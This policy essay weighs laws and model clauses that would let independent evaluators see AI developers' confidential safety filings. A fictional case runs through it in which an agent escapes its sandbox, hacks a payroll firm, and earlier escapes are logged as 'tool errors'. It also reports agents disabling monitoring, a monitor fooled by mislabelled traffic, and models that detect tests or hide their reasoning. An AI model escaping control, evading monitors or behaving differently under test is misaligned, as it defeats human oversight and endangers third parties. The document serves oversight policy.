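Annual auditors and verification organisations would both have a legal right to see a developer's unredacted documents, talk to its staff and examine its systems, as far as reasonably necessary for their work. This is much stronger than the access under the November 2026 agreements, which let OpenAI select the staff Apollo Research may interview. Disputes over access would be about what is "reasonably necessary", and a developer that wrongly refused could face daily fines.

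Verification organisations would have somewhat better terms than auditors. A developer may restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The developer can also impose security rules on a verification organisation, but these must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organisation must also describe in its report any important limits on its access.

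The developer would still choose and hire the verification organisation, which creates a temptation to please the client. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by putting the organisation's licence at risk. If a model turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the organisation that verified it generally loses its licence unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verification organisations therefore have a strong reason to record the problems they find in writing.

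Non-profits that specialise in a narrow area could also benefit, because a verification organisation can subcontract parts of an assessment. The subcontractor must follow the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules. For example, an accounting firm might hold the licence and pay a small laboratory to test for biological risks. The laboratory would have to be independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult if most of its income comes from developers.

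### Whether the Under Secretary could share the files

Suppose a verification organisation finds that Google's monitoring system overlooks messages between agents, and wants to know whether the same weakness has caused incidents at other companies. The Under Secretary would have every developer's incident reports, but the FRONTIER Act has no clause allowing the Under Secretary to give them to the organisation, and it requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to "personnel with a specific need to know".

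The Trade Secrets Act would be another obstacle because, under Chrysler, a power to collect information doesn't include a power to disclose it. The Under Secretary could try to authorise sharing by regulation, relying on a clause that allows any rules "reasonably necessary" to run the verification system. This argument would be strongest for earlier verification reports, because the bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" previous findings, which is hard to do without reading them. It would be much weaker for incident reports, because the need-to-know rule weighs against sharing them.

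A second organisation might not need the government's copy of an earlier report, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for at least five years and must give verification organisations the records they need. The lack of a sharing clause is therefore mainly a problem for evaluators who want to compare several companies, since no developer can supply its competitors' reports.

The bill does let information leave the Under Secretary's office in a few other ways:

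- State attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports, reports on internal use and verification reports. This is close to a duty to share, but the recipients are law enforcement officials.
- Congress and the President would get an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting by January 2028.
- If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model in an emergency, congressional committees receive the order within three days. The public can read final orders, with redactions.
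- A developer that contests a provisional emergency order at a hearing can see all the information the Secretary relied on.

The states' access might cause problems. One clause requires developers to send participating attorneys general redacted copies of verification reports, while another lets the attorneys general receive the reports themselves. The exemption from federal public-records requests might not protect a copy in a state's files. Developers have good reason to want both points settled before the bill becomes law.

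The FRONTIER Act's rule on hearings is also surprisingly broad. If the Secretary relied partly on an incident report from Anthropic when suspending an OpenAI model, the rule would entitle OpenAI to the report. The Act would thus give a developer under investigation a clearer right to government-held information than it gives any evaluator. The rule would not expressly protect Anthropic's secrets in the report, a problem the European Commission addresses with clean teams.

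### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States would lose many of the reports they now receive or soon will, but their attorneys general could get the federal reports instead.

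Those federal reports would often be better. A state attorney general might receive a detailed verification report instead of a short statement about an incident. But the state would depend on the Under Secretary's procedures to get the report, and it couldn't demand new kinds of information from developers when a new danger emerged.

SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive the ban, at least in large part, because they mainly regulate auditors. A state could also argue that it may still order its own officials to share reports with evaluators, since the ban concerns obligations on developers. That argument might succeed for reports the state already had, but the federal rules on secure transmission could forbid the state to pass on reports it received from the Under Secretary.

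### Unredacted findings and assigned evaluators

California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November 2026, discusses going further than SB 813 by giving evaluators' unredacted findings to the state and by letting the state assign evaluators to developers.

Unredacted findings would help officials judge whether a developer had removed too much from the public version. But the information would again go to government, so other evaluators would benefit only if the state could pass the findings on or publish more of them.

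If the state assigned evaluators, they would have less reason than METR's investigators to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. They might try to please the state instead, though the state has less to lose from a critical report on a developer than the developer does. The state would also need enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

### The federal testing centre

The US government already tests frontier models without any of these laws, under voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI. The centre has no statutory power to demand a model or a document, so developers can decline its requests.

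The Trade Secrets Act limits what the centre's staff can disclose about a developer's confidential business information. They could discuss it with an outside evaluator if the developer consented, but a voluntary agreement that promises secrecy does not authorize them to do so without that consent. Exemption 4 would also protect most of this information from public-records requests.

The centre can still publish useful results. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published a joint report with its British counterpart on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models. To test closed models, the centre needs the developer's consent, as METR does.

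One advantage of voluntary agreements is that a developer may show the centre an unreleased model sooner if it trusts the centre not to pass on what it learns. If Congress required the centre to share everything with outside evaluators, some developers might stop volunteering. Requiring the centre to share is therefore safer when developers are also required to report.

### Who can get information from the government

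The table compares the main texts. The third column lists only recipients outside the body that collects the information.

| Text and status | What the government receives | Who can get it from the government | Exempt from public-records requests? | Evaluators' direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, employees' reports | State and federal government bodies, at the state's discretion; internal-use summaries aren't on the list | Yes | None |
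| EU AI Act, in force, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | The scientific panel and appointed experts, if the Commission agrees | Partly, through the exception for commercial interests | Testing before release and access to released models, from signatories |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, main duties due by 2028 and 2029 | Information about auditors and their methods | The public, for auditors' registration details | SB 813 adds no exemption | None |
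| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Unredacted safety documents, incident reports, verification reports | State attorneys general who opt in; a developer contesting an emergency order | Yes, for verification material | Records, staff and systems, for auditors and verification organisations |

Only the EU rules expressly let outside experts see company information that the regulator has obtained, and those experts must work for the regulator or sit on its panel. None of these laws or bills gives an independent evaluator a right to see a developer's confidential filings.

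An evaluator hired by a developer under the FRONTIER Act arguably doesn't need such a right, because it can get the same documents from the developer, along with interviews and access to its systems. But a university researcher who suspects that the evaluator missed something can read only the redacted report. The evaluator's access also doesn't help anyone compare incidents across companies. Only the Under Secretary and the participating attorneys general would have every developer's incident reports, and the bill doesn't require any of them to employ staff who could analyse the reports.

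## A duty to share applied to a frontier AI developer

The following example uses fictional companies, dates and findings to show how an evaluator's right to see a frontier developer's confidential filings would work.

Corvid AI, a frontier developer, tests an agent's hacking skills in a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to keep the agent off the internet. One Saturday, the agent escapes and breaks into a payroll company's servers. The law requires Corvid to file three unredacted records with its regulator, the Agency:

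- an incident report, in which Corvid writes that its monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes
- the risk assessment it wrote before the test, in which it claimed that staff would stop an escaped agent within an hour
- the test logs, which record what the agent did in this test and earlier ones.

Harbour Lab, a non-profit evaluator that the Agency has accredited, reads the public summary of the risk assessment and doubts the one-hour claim. It asks the Agency for all three records.

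### A model clause

> (1) Notwithstanding section 1905 of title 18, the Agency shall give an accredited evaluator any incident report, risk assessment or test log filed under this Act that the evaluator needs to check a developer's claim about catastrophic risk. (2) The Agency shall give access within 30 days of the request. A lawsuit does not extend this period unless a court orders an extension. (3) The developer may object to the sharing of particular passages within 10 days of notice. It shall give reasons and propose another way to meet the evaluator's need. (4) The Agency may withhold a passage only if the evaluator does not need it or if no safeguard would make sharing it safe. It shall describe each passage it withholds. (5) The evaluator shall use the information only to check developers' claims about catastrophic risk. Knowingly misusing it is an offence. (6) The evaluator may publish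 its findings after giving the developer 14 days to correct errors of fact. Within a further 7 days, the Agency may remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and it shall mark each removal.

The rule on lawsuits comes from US chemicals law, which lets EPA share data with a state even if the company sues. Without this rule, Corvid could keep the case in court until the model was obsolete. The duty to propose an alternative comes from the EU's Digital Services Act.

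The Agency's remaining discretion is mostly in deciding what an evaluator "needs". The evaluator has to name a claim and explain how each record bears on it, which prevents a general search through Corvid's files. This requirement also makes unsuspected problems harder to find, so the clause lets evaluators use what they read to check other claims about catastrophic risk.

### From request to publication

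Harbour Lab sends its request on day 1. By day 3, the Agency has confirmed that the lab's accreditation is current and that the one-hour claim concerns catastrophic risk. These checks are quick because the Agency did the difficult vetting when it accredited Harbour Lab, whereas researchers who use the Digital Services Act have to prove their credentials with each application.

The conflict check takes until day 5. Harbour Lab has proposed a team of five. One member left Corvid eight months ago and still owns shares in it, so the Agency excludes her. Another tested a Corvid model last year under an unpaid contract. Excluding everyone who has done similar work would rule out many of the best evaluators, so the Agency lets him stay but requires the final report to mention the contract. The four remaining members sign a data use agreement, and the Agency notifies Corvid.

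Corvid objects on day 15. It wants to withhold an appendix on training methods and the transcripts that show how the agent broke in. It also wants to replace the logs with a summary, because they contain the names of the payroll company's employees. The Agency rejects the summary, since Harbour Lab would have nothing to check it against, and removes the names from the logs instead. By day 25, the Agency has divided the file.

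| Item | Agency | Harbour Lab | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | No | No | A thief could run the model and remove its safeguards, and the question is about monitoring |
| Training methods | Yes | One passage, on how training rewarded the agent for passing tests | One sentence | Rivals would value the full recipe, but this passage may help explain the escape |
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes | Yes, including the break-in transcripts | Scores and a general description | Harbour Lab must check the scores, but working attacks would help criminals |
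| Incident timeline | Yes | Yes, without employees' names | Yes, apart from unfixed flaws | The timeline tests the one-hour claim and reveals little to competitors |

Anthropic has already let METR read documents on roughly these terms. METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions partly by their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could draw on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of another report. Documents often need explaining, so a fuller version of the clause would let evaluators send the developer written questions through the Agency.

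The Agency's secure environment opens on day 30. The logs are far too long for four people to read, so Harbour Lab needs AI to help, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The environment therefore needs enough computing power to run an AI model offline, preferably a model that Corvid didn't make. Harbour Lab uses the model to search the logs and checks the important passages by hand.

After six weeks, it has two main findings. The agent escaped at 2:10 on Saturday morning and the alarm went off 14 minutes later, as Corvid reported, but nobody stopped the agent until 9:05 on Monday, nearly 55 hours after the escape. The logs also show four earlier escapes that Corvid recorded as "tool errors" and left out of its risk assessment. The incident report was accurate about the alarm, but a reader could easily have concluded that Corvid had the situation under control.

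Harbour Lab sends its draft to Corvid and the Agency on day 72. Corvid produces firewall records that were not in the filed logs. They show that an engineer cut the agent's internet connection at 9:40 on Sunday evening. Harbour Lab checks the records and changes the figure in its draft from 55 hours to 43 and a half. Corvid also asks Harbour Lab to remove the mention of the four earlier escapes. Harbour Lab refuses, and Corvid can only publish a response.

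Corvid also wants to delay publication until it has fixed the cause of the slow response, which is that nobody reads alerts at weekends. OpenAI's principles for assessors similarly include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying this one fact is reasonable because an attacker could use it to choose when to strike, but the risk wouldn't justify holding back the whole report. The Agency therefore publishes the report on day 93 without the sentence about weekends, which it adds once Corvid has arranged weekend cover.

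### The same case with Harbour Lab inside Corvid

The law could instead require Corvid to admit Harbour Lab directly. Anthropic's agreement with METR offers a template. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story from October 2026, reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

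Few evaluators have terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, need approval to publish. A direct duty to share could make METR's terms the legal minimum for all evaluators.

Harbour Lab would probably finish much sooner if it already had people inside the developer. The Hugging Face investigators published their report within about a month of reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Newcomers would take longer to start. Transluce negotiated terms with OpenAI before announcing their pilot in mid-November, with work to begin in early December. OpenAI still had the right to review and approve Transluce's staff.

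Harbour Lab could also learn more by asking the engineer on duty why nobody answered the alarm, putting the same agent in another test, and trying to fool the monitoring system. METR did something similar at Anthropic in March 2026, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found that changing a single setting mislabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. Anthropic had not known about the flaw, so it couldn't have reported it in a filing.

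The drawback is that Harbour Lab would depend on Corvid every day. Corvid would supervise its work and could see what it was testing. Employees might also be afraid to talk. NPR reported that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the reason was ostensibly how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now be more cautious with outsiders.

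It is less clear which duty carries the greater risk of leaks. An evaluator at Corvid's offices might overhear plans unrelated to the incident. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that companies can protect secrets better on their own premises, with company devices and escorts, than when evaluators work remotely. It adds that evaluators under strict cooling-off rules could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Under the duty to share, Harbour Lab sees much less, but the Agency stores every developer's files in one place.

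| | Duty to share | Duty to admit evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 93 days in this case | Perhaps a month if evaluators are already inside; longer for newcomers |
| Independence | Evaluator depends on the Agency | Evaluator depends on the developer's staff and premises |
| Leak risk | Evaluators see selected files, but one agency holds all developers' secrets | Evaluators see more, mostly on the developer's own systems |
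| Cost | Mostly the Agency's: a secure environment and staff to divide files | Mostly the developer's and evaluator's: staff time, devices, workspace and a team at each developer |

The direct duty would be better for investigating Corvid's escape, because the most useful evidence is in its systems and its employees' memories. To find out whether other developers also record escapes as "tool errors", the duty to share would be better. A second opinion would also take little extra work under the duty to share, since another accredited evaluator could use the file the Agency has already divided.

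### Whether companies would report less

Corvid chose to write "tool error" in its logs. If it knows that outsiders may read them, it could choose even vaguer words next time. Aviation law takes this danger seriously. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not disclose safety information that people or companies provide voluntarily if it finds that:

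- disclosure would discourage them from providing that type of information
- receiving the information helps the FAA do its safety and security work
- withholding it would be consistent with that work.

Congress passed this law in 1996, and the FAA adopted the detailed rules in FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

The law is based on the assumption that disclosure can discourage reporting, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their mistakes. According to an account by Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came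 from confidentiality. In the United States, the FAA started a reporting scheme for pilots in 1975, but handed it to NASA the following year because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences.

These examples are only partly relevant to Corvid. A controller who reports a near miss is often the only person who knows about it, and could lose their job by reporting it. But Corvid is a company that is legally required to report, and it commits an offence if it doesn't. US aviation law makes a similar distinction. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* protects reports from public release if the sender submitted them voluntarily and no other law required them.

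Aviation law also distinguishes sharing information with outsiders from publishing it. In 2024, Congress extended the ban on disclosure to any "third party" that receives protected information from the FAA, which implies that outsiders can receive it. NASA publishes many pilots' reports after removing the names. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to give evaluators compulsory filings in full and anonymised versions of voluntary ones, such as reports of near misses.

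Too much confidentiality can also hide a regulator's failures. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The public found out the following year, after FAA inspectors went to Congress. In 2012, Congress ordered the FAA's inspectors to verify that airlines were fixing the underlying causes of the violations they disclosed. It also told the Transportation Department's inspector general to check whether the FAA was preventing abuse of the disclosure scheme.

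Developers may be more worried about lawsuits than about evaluators. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that its agents had disabled monitoring. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that disclosing less is safer, but Bonta also complained about OpenAI's lack of transparency, so saying little wouldn't necessarily have protected the company.

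Evaluators' notes could add to this fear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The clause could stop people who sue Corvid from demanding Harbour Lab's notes but still let them demand Corvid's own records. Corvid's legal position would then be much the same as if it had never shared the file, at least until Harbour Lab published its findings.

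A better clause can therefore address most of the worry about formal reports. It can also list what the logs must contain, so Corvid can't satisfy the law with an empty file. But it can do little about engineers who discuss an escape in person to avoid leaving a written record.

### Leaks

Hackers also target evaluators. As of August 2026, METR had described two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, but could if they had enough access.

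Even if each team is unlikely to leak the data, the risk becomes a concern when many teams receive it. If, for illustration, each team had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two teams and nearly 10% with ten.

The clause protects well against file theft, because Harbour Lab reads the records in the Agency's secure environment and takes no copies. But evaluators could still repeat what they remember. If the transcripts reveal a simple trick for escaping from a sandbox, an evaluator could explain it to a friend in one sentence. Criminal penalties would deter most people, but a criminal or a foreign government might pay a lot for a leaked attack method.

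The Agency should share this small class of information with fewer people. The clause could let only two evaluators at a time see attack methods until the developer has fixed the flaw. The Agency would then have to choose between applicants, so it would need a neutral rule, such as first come, first served. Other evaluators could still read the rest of the file.

### A regulator that is weak or takes sides

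The clause gives the Agency 30 days from the request to check the evaluator, hear the developer's objections and divide a file that may contain millions of lines of logs. This is much harder than EPA's work on requests for confidential chemical data, because a chemical's identity is usually much simpler than an agent's behaviour. The Agency would also struggle to recruit. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, where they earn salaries that universities can't match, and government agencies presumably can't match them either.

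Sharing relieves part of this problem, because Harbour Lab does the analysis that the Agency might lack the staff to do. The Agency still has to handle the file, but the law could reduce this work by requiring Corvid to submit its proposed redactions, with reasons, with the logs. Congress would also have to provide enough money, which the clause cannot guarantee.

The Agency might also have little data to share. Under California's SB 53, it would have received only a short statement about the incident, so Harbour Lab would have learned nothing about the missing 43 hours. A duty to share would achieve little unless the legislature also required developers to file more information with the Agency.

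Political interference is harder to prevent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the US government, but Hatheway reported in May 2026 that industry sources had told The New York Times the center had been "sidelined". The administration was then considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan how new models would be vetted, possibly with intelligence officials overseeing the reviews. Hatheway objected that companies shouldn't help design the oversight of their own products.

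In August, the White House reportedly decided not to publish its framework for voluntary tests. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that secret testing can't build public trust because nobody outside the process knows the criteria or who the evaluators are. People may suspect that a model passed because the company has political friends, or failed because it has political enemies. He accepts that governments should keep secret any details that would help attackers. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but people who want much stricter regulation could make the same argument.

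A duty to share answers this objection better than most others. An independent evaluator publishes its findings, and readers can see how much the Agency removed. The Agency would have to share the files of a company the president favours on the same terms as any other company's. The clause should also require the Agency to publish its accreditation criteria and a list of requests and their outcomes, so that any pattern of favouritism is visible.

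A determined government could still get round the clause by refusing to accredit critical evaluators, cutting the Agency's budget or letting deadlines pass. Evaluators could sue, but the model might be out of use before a court ruled. Automatic approval would help with accreditation, as it does with Medicare's measures, but it wouldn't give Harbour Lab the files, because someone at the Agency would still have to open the secure environment. A partial solution is to have Corvid file with two bodies, for example a federal agency and a state one, each with its own duty to share.

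### What Corvid's files can't show

Harbour Lab proved that Corvid responded slowly. The lab can't tell from the files whether the agent would escape again now that Corvid has changed the sandbox, so someone has to test the model to find out.

The files can also be wrong in ways nobody at the company has noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment. An evaluator who had only those test results could have truthfully confirmed that Anthropic had passed its own checks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists fewer missed dangers (false negatives) among the main benefits of deeper access. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding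 that access was decisive for detecting manipulated responses, though their models were tiny.

Still, training logs can reveal things that an evaluator with access only to the released model might miss. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that detects a test may behave better during it. Some warning signs also appear partway through training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to make it sound innocent.

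Adding a seventh subsection to the clause would help:

> (7) If an evaluator shows that the records cannot settle whether a claim is true, the Agency shall order the developer to let the evaluator test the model, on the developer's premises if necessary.

This would make the duty to share a first step towards direct access. Corvid would have to admit evaluators only for questions its files left unanswered, and Harbour Lab would arrive knowing what to test. Corvid would also have a reason to file better records, since they might make a visit unnecessary.

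The new subsection wouldn't help if the model were no longer available, as happened with the main model from the Hugging Face break-in. The law could require Corvid to keep a working copy for a year after a serious incident. Corvid would have to guard that copy carefully, because the model has escaped before.
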